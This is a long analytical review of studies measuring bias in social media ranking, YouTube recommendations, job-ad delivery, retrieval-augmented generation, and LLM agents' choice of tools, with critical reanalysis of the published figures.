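Facebook's ranking changed during those three months. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes around the election, designed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The usual ranking was the control condition, so the study compared the chronological feed with a ranking that changed partway through. Guess and colleagues had not reported this. According to Courthouse News, the study's independent observer, Michael Wagner, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

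Two studies allow a rough estimate of how much the emergency changes affected the experiment's result. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower with Facebook's ranking than in chronological order. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% in the period after 3 November. Suppose the emergency changes caused this whole fall and affected only ranked feeds. If they had been active for the entire experiment, the ranking's advantage without them would have been about 22% (0.591 divided by 0.76 is 0.78). Only 50 of the experiment's 91 days came after 3 November, so the advantage would have been nearer 32%.

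This correction is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of election rumours may have hidden part of the fall. Facebook's ordinary ranking still seems to have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have, but the difference was probably much smaller than 41%.

Random assignment keeps the comparison between two groups fair over the same weeks, but it can't guarantee the same difference a year later under another ranking. Bagchi and colleagues add that platforms, unlike researchers, don't register their plans in advance, so a company that knew of a study could improve its algorithm while the study ran. Independent experiments such as the one on X lessen that risk, although the researchers who run them may not find out if the algorithm changes.

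### Four bots with the same past

Experiments with real users rarely include enough people with extreme viewing habits, and they can't make anyone follow every recommendation. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts to get around both problems. They started with the browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022 and extracted runs of 120 YouTube videos that one person had watched in a row. They then chose 125 of these histories, which they call focal users. Of the 125, 32 contained almost only centrist news and 93 contained mostly far-right news, a type that made up about 1% of all the histories.

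For each focal user, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about each of them. For the next 60 videos they went separate ways:

- The control bot kept following the real person's history.
- The "up next" bot always took the top video in the sidebar.
- The "random sidebar" bot picked at random from the first 30 videos in the sidebar.
- The "random homepage" bot picked at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage.

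The team repeated this 2.61 times per focal user on average, because YouTube's responses vary even for identical accounts. This produced 1,304 trajectories of 120 videos each. The team gave each video a partisan score based on its channel, with positive scores for the right. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.08.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues define the user's *preference* as the control bot's score minus the score of a bot that follows recommendations. A positive number means that the real person watched more right-leaning videos than the recommendations alone would have supplied:

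| Rule | Estimated preference | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random sidebar | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random homepage | 0.047 | 0.59 |

All three estimates are clearly above zero. Each is the intercept of a regression that also includes the kinds of videos in the first 60, not a plain average. Every far-right video among those 60 adds another 0.002 to 0.003 to the gap, so ten of them add about as much as the whole "up next" estimate. The differences were small for centrist users. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results, so the recommendations seem to pull heavy partisans on both sides towards the middle.

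A second experiment, with 44 far-right focal users, measured how quickly a user's earlier viewing stops affecting YouTube's recommendations. After 30 far-right videos, some bots switched to the history of a centrist user, while others continued as before. For the bots that switched, far-right videos had practically disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos. The homepage became neutral on average after about 30 but still showed a few far-right videos after 90. When the bots had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the homepage took longer to change, but the sidebar did not.

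### What the bots separate

The main experiment separates what a person goes on to watch from what YouTube would have recommended, but it doesn't separate YouTube's ranking from the supply of videos. Suppose that 1% of the available news videos are far-right, and that the recommender gives them ten times the weight of other videos for someone who likes them. By the two-number model's formula, 9.2% of that person's recommendations are far-right. If half of what the person watches is far-right, a bot that follows the recommendations will watch a much smaller share of far-right videos than the person does, even though the recommender has amplified them almost tenfold relative to supply. A neutral recommender would produce the same 9.2% if 9.2% of the available videos were far-right.

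Separating a model's own bias from the bias of its pool requires access to the pool. *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer, 2024) lists the hidden video database among the reasons YouTube's recommender is a black box to outsiders.

The preference estimate can also include the effect of past recommendations, because the real histories came from people who were already using YouTube. If the sidebar nudged someone to the right in 2022, the recorded history includes that shift, and the subtraction counts it as preference. The study is good evidence that blindly following YouTube's suggestions in early 2023 made a heavy partisan's viewing more moderate, but weaker evidence that the partisan viewing came from the person's preferences alone.

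The forgetting experiment provides better evidence about supply. Bots that switched and bots that didn't used the same YouTube at about the same time, so a general shortage of far-right videos can't explain why only one set stopped receiving them. The difference must come from how the system responds to the account, though candidate generation and the final ranking could both be involved.

The "up next" and "random sidebar" bots both choose from the sidebar, so they also allow a comparison within a pool. Going by the two intercepts, the top video was more moderate than the rest by 0.013. However, the bots share the same pool only for the first choice, because after that they have watched different videos and see different sidebars.

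### Can bots stand in for people?

The bots in this method don't watch exactly as people do. Hosseinmardi and colleagues played each video for half the time the real person had watched it, up to ten minutes, and squeezed several months of viewing into two or three days. They think this made little difference but can't rule out a larger effect. Using real histories at least keeps the order and mixture of videos realistic, whereas many other audits use invented histories. In the abortion study by Lahsaini and colleagues, six profiles watched only videos with "abortion" in the title, for about ten seconds each, which hardly anyone does. Of the most prominent recommendations, 58.4% were in favour of abortion rights. With one account per profile, it is hard to distinguish real differences between profiles from YouTube's ordinary variation.

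Artificial accounts are useful because they do only what the experimenter wants. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, had bots watch 40 videos on one topic and then try to get rid of that topic. Clicking "Not interested" on homepage recommendations about the topic worked best, removing 88% of them on average. In an earlier field experiment, which tested such buttons on real users through a browser extension, "Don't recommend channel" worked best. Liu and colleagues note that the real users could also watch similar videos or press other buttons, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one button. The two studies also measured success differently, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. Bots are better for finding out what a button does, though the field experiment is a better guide to what a typical user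 will get from it.

Liu and colleagues' tests also help interpret the forgetting experiment. They found that neither watching a topic nor trying to remove it had much effect on the recommendations beside a video. This sidebar probably depends heavily on the video that is playing. If so, its quick "forgetting" may largely reflect the bots' switch to centrist videos, and the homepage, which changed more slowly, is the better measure of how long past viewing affects YouTube's recommendations.

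### Two advertisements for the same kind of job

Experiments that change an attribute of the item don't need simulated viewers. An employer can place a job advertisement, let the platform decide who sees it, and find that most viewers are men. That alone is little evidence that the platform's model is biased, because more men than women in the audience may be qualified for the job, or women may be more expensive to reach that day.

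Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, dealt with this by placing two advertisements at the same time, to the same audience, for jobs with similar requirements at companies with different workforces. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, a grocery service with many more women. Other pairs advertised for software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and for sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.

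In a simple additive version of the argument, women's share of the people who see advertisement A is

$$s_A=b+d_A.$$

Here $b$ covers everything the two advertisements have in common, including the share of qualified women and the cost of reaching them, and $d_A$ is the system's response to that particular advertisement. Subtracting the other advertisement gives

$$s_A-s_B=d_A-d_B,$$

so the qualified audience cancels out without anyone having to measure it. On Facebook, Imana and colleagues found a difference by gender that qualifications could not explain. They found none on LinkedIn, which is weaker than showing that there was none.

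This design holds the pool fixed better than the feed experiments do, because both advertisements target the same people at the same time. But a bias that affects both advertisements equally cancels out, as it does with matched résumés. Suppose women are 40% of the qualified audience, and the system shows one driver job to a group that is 20% women and the other to a group that is 30% women. The test measures the 10-point gap between the two groups but not how far both fall below 40%. It also can't identify the mechanism, because the delivery figures would look the same whether the platform learned from past clicks that women respond more to Instacart or picked up the existing workforce's gender makeup from its training data.

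### Other people's feeds

Feed experiments change what some users see and leave everyone else's feed unchanged. People in Twitter's chronological group still read tweets that friends with ranked timelines had found and passed on, so ranking still affected them indirectly. The usual analysis of a randomized experiment assumes that one person's result doesn't depend on another person's group. Huszár and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails on Twitter. They argue that these spillovers probably make the two groups more alike, so that the true effects are larger than the measured ones. That is reasonable for the reach of a tweet, though they don't prove it. The Facebook experiment had the same problem, since the participants' friends kept their ranked feeds.

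Ranking may also change what people write. If angry posts reach more people, politicians and publishers have a reason to produce more of them, which then appear in both chronological and ranked feeds. Because both groups see the angrier posts, comparing the groups misses this effect. The journal version of *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this criticism of the Facebook study. Experiments with bots miss the effect too, because a few hundred accounts are too few to change what creators make.

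A platform could in principle change the ranking in some regions and not in others. Ravi Iyer and Schroeder consider it impossible to randomly assign entire communities to use or not use a platform for a long period. Changing only the ranking would be easier, but with few regions, chance differences between them could hide all but large effects.

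## In retrieval-augmented generation, does the skew come from the documents or the language model?

The corpus, retriever and language model in a retrieval-augmented system are separate parts, so a developer can test the system by replacing any one of them, which outsiders can't do with a social network. If such a system names a man when asked for a famous singer, the corpus may hold more pages about men, the retriever may rank those pages higher, or the language model may favour men regardless of the retrieved text. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) measures how these biases combine.

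### One scale for every part

Kim and colleagues score each document and each answer +1 if it belongs to one group, −1 if it belongs to the opposing group, and 0 if it belongs to both or neither. For gender, +1 means women and −1 means men. For politics, +1 means conservative and −1 means liberal. The bias of a set of documents or answers is its mean score, which runs from −1 to 1, a measure adapted partly from one that Kulshrestha and colleagues used on Twitter. If every item belongs to exactly one group, a bias of $b$ means that $(1+b)/2$ of the items belong to the +1 group, so a gender bias of −0.52 corresponds to 24% women and 76% men.

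The same formula gives four figures:

- *Corpus bias* ($C$) is the mean over all the documents in the corpus.
- *Retrieved-document bias* ($E$) is the mean over the documents that the retriever ranks first, one per question.
- *Closed-book bias* ($L$) is the mean over the language model's answers when it has no document.
- *System bias* ($R$) is the mean over its answers when it has the retrieved document.

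The baseline is an even split, and Kim and colleagues wrote the questions to suit it. For example, "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" can be answered correctly with either a man or a woman, so a system can score −1 even if all its answers are correct. The political questions offer a liberal and a conservative statement on a topic such as gun control, and the language model picks one.

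The political scores of the documents are less reliable than the scores of the answers, because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which way each document leaned. On a small test set, it agreed with human annotators 60% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another only 64% of the time.

### The retriever's score includes the corpus

If a corpus contains only documents about women, every retriever has an $E$ of +1. Kim and colleagues therefore treat retriever bias and corpus bias as inseparable in this measure. Their own results show how much the corpus matters. The same retriever, GTE-base, scored −0.25 on passages from Wikipedia and −0.52 on a small validation corpus with two documents about women and two about men for each question. The validation figure is closer to the retriever's own preference, since neither group had a head start. (Passages that mention both genders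 or neither may also have pulled the Wikipedia figure towards zero.)

Subtracting $C$ from $E$ helps only a little. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a collection of biographies with a bias of −0.49, meaning about 75% were of men. The retriever's top-ranked documents had a bias of −0.80, or 90% men. Under the two-number model, the retriever gave men's biographies about three times the weight of women's. But the questions asked about particular occupations, and if 85% of the biographies that fitted a typical question were of men, the retriever would have given men's biographies only 1.6 times the weight. The retrieved documents should be compared with the documents that could answer the question, but a corpus average also includes those that couldn't.

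For political bias, the same study used a corpus with a liberal and a conservative statement on every topic. The corpus bias was therefore zero, so the retriever's bias score of −0.12 can be attributed mostly to the retriever itself.

*Masking or Mitigating?* (2026) measures bias using the scores of many documents instead of just which one ranks first. It correlates a retriever's scores with a feature of the documents, such as their length, and treats a correlation near zero as a lack of systematic bias. The correlation still depends on the corpus, because short documents may be more relevant in some collections. Noise can also lower it. When the researchers rephrased the queries, the retriever's preference for answers in certain positions seemed to weaken mainly because retrieval had become noisier.

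### Joining biased retrievers to six language models

Kim and colleagues propose that system bias follows a straight line:

$$R = sE + L + \varepsilon.$$

The *sensitivity* $s$ measures how much the answers' leaning changes when the documents' leaning changes. At $s=0$ the language model's answers don't depend on the documents' leaning, and at $s=1$ a change in $E$ produces an equal change in $R$. The error term $\varepsilon$ covers other influences, such as how relevant or well written the documents are.

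They first measured the existing biases. The retrieved documents scored −0.25 for gender and −0.43 for politics.

| Language model | Gender, closed-book | Gender, with retrieval | Politics, closed-book | Politics, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| Llama 70B | −0.61 | −0.56 | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Llama 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 | −0.81 | −0.47 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.53 | −0.51 | −0.14 | −0.25 |
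| Gemma 27B | −0.51 | −0.52 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.67 | −0.66 | −0.81 | −0.52 |

Llama 8B's lean towards men grew from −0.52 without retrieved documents to −0.62 with them. The documents' own lean was only −0.25, so the combined result cannot be a weighted average of the model's lean and the documents'. In politics, retrieval made the Llama and Mistral systems less liberal and the Gemma systems slightly more liberal.

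To find the line, the team needed retrievers with many different values of $E$. They fine-tuned GTE-base 60 times for each topic, training it to rank documents about women above documents about men, or documents with conservative views above those with liberal views. To preserve the retriever's general ability, they trained only the last few layers in some versions and averaged the new parameters with the old ones in others. They then chose 20 retrievers per topic, spread across the range of $E$, and combined each with all six language models, making 240 systems.

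Asked who was known for leading a movement for civil rights, Llama 405B named Martin Luther King Jr. when the original retriever returned a passage on him, and Rosa Parks when a fine-tuned retriever returned a passage on her.

In all six language models, $R$ rose roughly linearly with $E$. For Llama 8B on gender, the line reached zero at $E=0.38$, which corresponds to 69% of the documents being about women if each is about one gender. With an unbiased retriever, the system would still have favoured men. On politics, the line reached zero at 0.53 for Mistral, 0.40 for Llama 8B, 0.11 for Llama 70B and 0.04 for Llama 405B. A retriever with 109 million parameters could therefore offset the bias of a language model with 405 billion. But none of the retrievers could bring Qwen 2 7B to zero on politics, because it had a strong liberal lean and hardly responded to the documents.

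### Does closed-book bias persist when the model has documents?

According to the equation, when the documents are balanced ($E=0$), the system bias equals $L$, apart from the error. The political result for Llama 405B contradicts this. Its closed-book bias is −0.81, yet its system bias reaches zero at $E=0.04$. If the error were zero, $s$ would have to be 0.81/0.04, or about 20, which is impossible on a scale from −1 to 1. If $s$ is between 0 and 1, the system bias at $E=0$ must be between −0.04 and 0. The error is then at least about +0.77, nearly as large as $L$ and opposite in sign.

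Kim and colleagues acknowledge that $R$ doesn't equal $L$ at $E=0$, which is why they included $\varepsilon$. They call $\varepsilon$ noise, but a gap of this size is systematic.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of each slope from two points. One is the original retriever, which has $E=-0.43$ and $R=-0.47$ for Llama 405B on politics, for example. The other is the point where the fitted line reaches zero. The slopes and intercepts below are calculated from these pairs of points; Kim and colleagues did not publish them. The calculations assume that the original retriever lies on the same line as the fine-tuned ones.

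| Topic and language model | Closed-book bias (L) | Slope (s) | Intercept | (1 − s)L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, Llama 8B | −0.85 | 0.60 | −0.24 | −0.34 |
| Politics, Llama 70B | −0.89 | 0.93 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Politics, Llama 405B | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Politics, Mistral 7B | −0.81 | 0.54 | −0.29 | −0.37 |
| Gender, Llama 8B | −0.52 | 0.98 | −0.37 | −0.01 |
| Gender, Llama 70B | −0.61 | 0.95 | −0.32 | −0.03 |
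| Gender, Llama 405B | −0.57 | 1.12 | −0.36 | +0.07 |

The last column tests a different idea, in which documents displace the language model's own leaning instead of adding to it. Suppose the language model follows the document with probability $s$ and otherwise answers as it would have done without one. Then

$$R = sE + (1-s)L.$$

This formula always gives a value between −1 and 1, unlike the additive one, which gives −1.81 for $E=-1$, $s=1$ and $L=-0.81$. It fits the political figures fairly well. The more closely a model follows the documents, the less of its closed-book bias remains.

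It fails for gender, where the slopes are close to 1 but an intercept of about −0.35 remains. One possible reason is that a passage that mentions both a man and a woman, or nobody, scores zero and leaves the choice of name to the language model. Another possible reason is a difference in the prompts. The political prompt asked for the best answer "based on the CONTEXT" when it included a document, but the closed-book version did not. The gender prompts gave the same instruction with and without a document. Part of the drop in the political intercepts may therefore come from the instruction rather than the documents.

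By these calculations, the documents account for −0.43 of the −0.47 skew for Llama 405B on politics, but only about −0.25 of the −0.62 for Llama 8B on gender. The larger part of the gender skew comes from how the language model answers when the documents don't settle the matter. Comparing −0.52 with −0.62 would have suggested that retrieval added only −0.10.

Closed-book bias also depends on how the question is asked. Llama 8B scored −0.52 on gender when Kim and colleagues let it name anyone, but −0.07 when Zhao and colleagues had it choose between a named man and a named woman.

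Refusals distort the figure further, because a refusal counts as zero. Without documents, Gemma 9B refused 89% of Zhao and colleagues' 200 political questions and scored −0.10, which implies that 21 of its 22 answers were liberal. It answered 7 of the 220 gender questions and chose the man every time, for a score of only −0.03. Mistral refused all 220 and scored zero, but with one retrieved document it refused under 1% and scored −0.78. Zhao and colleagues attribute the refusals to safeguards and warn against reading them as fairness. They also prompted the models to answer based on the context, which would give a model with no context another reason to refuse.

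A language model's score with balanced documents and the same instructions, which is the intercept of the line, estimates the model's own bias in a retrieval system better than closed-book bias does. Closed-book bias still helps predict what happens when the retriever finds nothing or the model doesn't use the retrieved documents.

### Several documents at once

Most systems give the language model more than one document. Zhao and colleagues extended the line to two, three and five documents, and they controlled the documents' groups directly instead of training retrievers. For each position in the list, a program draws a document from the +1 group with probability $m$ and from the other group with probability $1-m$. The expected bias at that position is

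$$E = m - (1-m) = 2m-1,$$

so $m=0.8$ gives $E=0.6$. With $k$ documents, system bias becomes

$$R=\sum_{p=1}^{k} w_pE_p + b,$$

where $w_p$ is the weight of position $p$ and $b$ is an intercept. The researchers estimate $b$ from runs with documents, so their predictions don't rely on closed-book bias.

In an invented example, two positions have weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and the intercept is −0.2. If the first document is about a woman 80% of the time and the second is 40% of the time, then $E_1=0.6$, $E_2=-0.2$, and $R=0.30-0.06-0.20=0.04$.

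They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 200 political and 220 gender questions. For each model and topic, they tried 36 combinations of probabilities with two documents, 64 with three and 243 with five. They fitted the weights to four fifths of the combinations and predicted the rest. They report that the line predicted system bias for unseen combinations in 17 of 24 settings (four models, two topics and three list lengths). The political predictions explained between 90% and 99% of the variation. For gender, the two-document predictions were just as good, but with five documents the figure for Gemma fell to 40%. This may be partly because Gemma refused about half of the gender questions when it had five documents.

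On politics, Llama and Gemma depended most on the documents at the top of the list, while Qwen spread its weight more evenly. On gender, Qwen gave more weight to later documents. Because of this position effect inside the language model, two lists with the same number of documents from each group, but in a different order, can produce different answers.

With five documents, some positions had negative weights for gender, so placing a woman's biography there made the language model slightly more likely to choose the man. Zhao and colleagues suggest that redundant or conflicting documents may cause this. Some of these weights may also be so small that chance could explain them.

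The method assumes *additivity*, meaning that changing one document has the same effect whatever the other documents are. That can't be exactly true. A tenth conservative statement on gun control presumably has less effect than the first, and a single opposing one may stand out. Zhao and colleagues describe the line as a first approximation, and it fits well in most of their settings.

### Swapping the documents themselves

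In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) ran the swap on 16 language models. Their documents were single sentences from public datasets, each stereotype ("women don't know how to drive") paired with its reverse ("men don't know how to drive"). The questions lacked the information needed to answer them. In one, a man and a woman arrived late for a meeting, and the model had to identify which of them was the secretary. The only correct answer is that nobody can tell. The score is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of reversed ones, so 100 corresponds to 1 on the earlier scale.

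With ten stereotyped sentences in the prompt, every model gave more stereotyped answers about gender than with ten reversed ones. The difference averaged 13.6 points and ranged from 3.7 to 28.0, even though the prompt included a warning that the sentences might contain stereotypes and an instruction to focus on the question. The reasoning model o4-mini answered about 95% of the questions correctly, but its bias still rose from 2.1 points without documents to 9.7 with the stereotyped sentences.

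For two models, Zhang and colleagues also varied the mixture:

| Stereotyped share of the collection | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24.0 | 4.6 | 19.4 |
| 75% | 20.7 | 2.6 | 18.1 |
| 50% | 15.4 | −3.1 | 18.5 |
| 25% | 11.5 | −5.3 | 16.8 |
| 0% | 10.2 | −8.4 | 18.6 |

The pool effect, from top to bottom, is 13.8 points for the smaller model and 13.0 for the larger. The selector effect, from left to right, is larger, at 16.8 to 19.4 points, so the choice of model matters more here than the choice of documents. The order of the swap hardly matters, because the interaction between the two extreme collections is only 0.8 points.

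Zhang and colleagues conclude that the documents are the main factor, which is a stronger claim than their results for all 16 models support. Swapping the stereotyped collection for the reversed one makes a difference of 13.6 points, while two models given the same collection differ on average by 11.9 points if it is stereotyped and 8.2 if it is reversed. The documents matter somewhat more, but only because the swap runs from one extreme to the other, and few real collections consist entirely of stereotypes.

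Retrieving ordinary text can also reduce bias. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, gave Llama 3 8B passages from Wikipedia or from a large crawl of the web. Its overall bias score, where higher means more biased, fell from 2.72 to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with the web pages. When they asked the model to reason step by step before answering, the score rose from 2.77 without documents to 3.41 and 3.53 with them. Whether the same corpora raised or lowered bias therefore depended on how the model answered. These are single runs, so small differences between individual categories of bias mean little, but the overall pattern was the same for both corpora.

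### What counting documents leaves out

Documents from the same group can differ in how much they influence the answer. Zhang and colleagues compared three retrievers on a mixed collection. BM25, which matches words, returned the fewest stereotyped sentences (46%, against 59% for the retriever Contriever), so it was the less biased of the two by the measure $E$. Yet four of the five language models gave their most stereotyped answers with BM25. GPT-3.5 scored 17.4 with BM25 and 9.8 with Contriever. BM25 probably found sentences that shared more words with the question and were harder for the language model to ignore, though the study didn't test this.

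Retrieval and answers can lean in opposite directions. In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B descriptions that fitted both a man and a woman, and asked which of the two fitted. On eight of nine topics, the retriever was more likely to find the woman's Wikipedia article than the man's. Yet on four of the nine, the system named only the man more often than only the woman.

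Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, distinguish three things that a count of documents doesn't separate. A group's *exposure* is how many of its documents reach the language model. Its *utility* is how much those documents improve the answer over one written without documents. Its *attribution* is how often a separate model judges that the finished answer follows from them. They studied a different kind of unfairness, whether a system writes better answers to questions about some groups than about others. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had to write a Wikipedia article from its title, or a title from the article, with ten other articles as context.

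Retrieval improved the average answer but usually widened the gap between groups. When Gemma wrote geography articles, the gap between the best-served and worst-served popularity levels, measured by overlap with the real article, grew from 8.3 points to 20.8 with BM25 retrieval. There were exceptions, such as a test on titles for military history in which the gap shrank from 10.8 points to 1.6.

Exposure, utility and attribution didn't predict these gaps consistently. In some tests, the groups whose documents the system retrieved and used most had the best answers, and in others they had the worst. Dehghan and McDonald suggest that groups with poor closed-book answers had more room to improve. The evidence is thin, since each correlation compares only four groups, and a perfect match or a perfect reversal in rank would arise by chance one time in twelve. Utility also can't fall below zero,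 so a document that makes the answer worse counts the same as one that makes no difference. Distinguishing these measures is still useful, because the language model may not use the extra documents when a developer raises a group's exposure.

### Is offsetting one bias with another a repair?

Zhao and colleagues turned their fitted line into a method called FARO for choosing documents. It starts from 20 candidates per question and changes the relevance score of candidate $i$ at position $p$ to

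$$\text{Rel}_i-\frac{\mu}{|Q|}\,w_p\,a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is +1 or −1 for the document's group, $|Q|$ is the number of questions and $\mu$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\mu=0$ the ranking is unchanged. FARO tries 81 values of $\mu$ and keeps the most relevant lists whose predicted system bias lies within 0.1 of zero. They then ran the language models on the chosen documents:

| Topic, model and number of documents | Bias before | Bias after | Relevance kept |
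|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, Llama, 2 | −0.26 | −0.04 | 0.98 |
| Politics, Qwen, 2 | −0.38 | +0.14 | 0.82 |
| Politics, Gemma, 2 | −0.15 | −0.16 | 1.00 |
| Gender, Llama, 2 | −0.80 | +0.02 | 0.89 |
| Gender, Gemma, 5 | −0.42 | −0.25 | 0.97 |

Relevance is scaled from 0 for the least relevant of the 20 candidates to 1 for the most relevant. The measured bias was within the tolerance in 8 of 12 political settings and 9 of 12 gender settings. Qwen overshot and became conservative. For Gemma on politics, FARO kept the most relevant documents, presumably because it wrongly predicted a bias within the tolerance. Relevance generally fell more for gender, because there were fewer biographies of women to choose from.

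The case for offsetting is that people read the answers, and either answer to these questions is correct. Training a small retriever or reordering documents also takes far less compute than retraining a large language model, and many developers can't retrain the model they use.

As with segregation on Facebook, however, an average near zero can hide opposite effects. Of the nine topics Park and colleagues studied, five leaned one way and four the other, so the average bias was −0.0004 even though the average size of the bias within a topic was 0.0175. A single correction for all topics would have made some worse, so they trained a separate version of the reranker, the model that picks 5 documents from the 30 retrieved, for each topic. They gave the language model one document at a time, recorded which person it named, and trained the reranker to prefer documents that supported the group the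 topic disfavoured. This cut the average size of the bias within a topic by 51% on the original questions and by 40% on another dataset, without reducing accuracy.

Whether adjusting the documents counts as a repair depends on how far they have to lean. For Llama 405B on politics, the system is balanced when the documents are almost balanced, so correcting them removes the cause. For Llama 8B, about 70% of the documents have to be conservative. The answers are then balanced, but readers who open the cited sources find a one-sided selection, and liberal publishers lose exposure to make up for the language model's leaning. This is better described as compensation, which can be reasonable when nothing else is available, provided the developer discloses it.

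Other repairs change the model or the documents directly. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 8,000 dialogues, each with a less biased and a more biased reply. Its bias score fell from 10.0 to 6.3 without documents, but only from 24.0 to 21.7 with stereotyped documents. The training reduced the model's own bias and left the effect of the documents about as large as before. Having GPT-3.5 summarise the retrieved sentences in neutral terms lowered Qwen's score with stereotyped documents from 24.0 to 18.3, and GPT-3.5's from 14.5 to 6.4. Neither method needs an opposing bias, but neither removed the skew entirely in these two models.

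### When the language model or the corpus changes

An offset is right only for the combination of parts it was tuned for. Suppose a developer tunes a retriever to $E=0.40$, which balances Llama 8B on politics, and later upgrades to Llama 405B. By the slopes calculated above, the system's bias becomes $1.00 \times (0.40-0.04)$, or +0.36, so about 68% of its answers are conservative. The upgrade would have reversed the skew without any change to the retriever. On gender, the same upgrade would do little harm, because the two models' balancing points are close (0.38 and 0.32) and the new bias would be about +0.07. The language models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow documents to a different degree.

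Changes in the corpus affect system bias through the retriever. Suppose 25% of the relevant documents are about women, and the retriever gives these documents 6.7 times the weight of the others. Under the two-number model, 69% of the retrieved documents are about women and $E$ is 0.38, which offsets Llama 8B's bias. If the share of relevant documents about women rises to 28%, $E$ becomes 0.44 and system bias about +0.06. If the developer corrects the imbalance in the corpus by raising the share to 50%, $E$ becomes 0.74 and system bias about +0.35, so the same retriever weighting would then skew the system toward women.

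Kim and colleagues tested this with small corpora whose balance they could set. A retriever tuned for a balanced corpus kept system bias close to zero when the corpus shifted slightly. Over larger shifts, system bias rose linearly with corpus bias, but this relationship did not hold for a heavily reverse-biased retriever. The pattern for retrievers looked similar on other large corpora. Zhao and colleagues applied their fitted weights to a different set of political questions, and the bias stayed below that of the uncorrected system, though they advise caution because the estimated weights changed somewhat.

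A developer can't yet work out the right offset by looking at the parts separately. Kim and colleagues say that choosing a retriever requires test questions like the real ones and a language model with the same sensitivity as the one in use. They add that the prompt may change this sensitivity, so even a new instruction about how to use the documents is a reason to measure the system again.

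## Do agents that choose tools and products have preferences of their own?

An auditor can often compare software tools that are equal in everything except the company that provides them. This isn't possible with retrieved passages, because two passages about different people are never quite interchangeable. Several companies sell weather forecasts through an *API* (an interface that other programs can call), and any of them can tell an agent the temperature in Paris. If an agent can call five such services and one of them gets half of the calls, the makeup of the pool can't be the reason, because each company has one tool in it. Under both the uniform and merit baselines, each tool would get a fifth of the calls.

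The order of the list can also affect the choice. Suppose the selector gives tool $i$ a weight $a_i$ and position $j$ a weight $b_j$, and chooses in proportion to $a_i b_j$. In a single list, a tool that gets most of the calls may have a large $a_i$, or it may just be listed first. If the auditor shows the same tools in every order, each tool appears in each position equally often. Any difference between the tools' totals must then come from $a_i$, and any difference between the positions' totals from $b_j$.

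Five tools have 120 possible orders, but five orders are enough to put every tool in every position once. The auditor starts with ABCDE and repeatedly moves the first tool to the end. These rotations barely change which tools are adjacent (B comes right after A in four of the five lists), so adjacency could still affect the results.

### Ten groups of five tools

In *BIASBUSTERS*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran this design on tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace for APIs. They formed ten groups, each with five tools that do the same job, such as translating text or turning an address into coordinates. GPT-4 removed tools that didn't fit, and the researchers checked the groups by hand. For each group, they collected 100 requests that any of the five tools could fulfil and ran every request with all five rotations, giving 500 choices per group. They repeated the experiment three times.

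They measured bias by the *total variation distance* from a uniform choice. If tool $i$ gets a share $P_i$ of the calls and there are $K$ tools, the distance is

$$\delta=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i-\frac{1}{K}\right|.$$

Suppose the five shares are 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. They differ from 20% by 0.30, 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. These differences add up to 0.60, and the distance is half of that, 0.30. This means 30 of every 100 calls would have to go to a different tool to make the shares equal. With five tools, the distance runs from 0 to 0.8. The same formula applied to positions instead of tools measures the position effect.

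| Model | Tool preference | Position preference | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |

Chance explains very little of this. A perfectly random selector would score about 0.04 over 500 choices.

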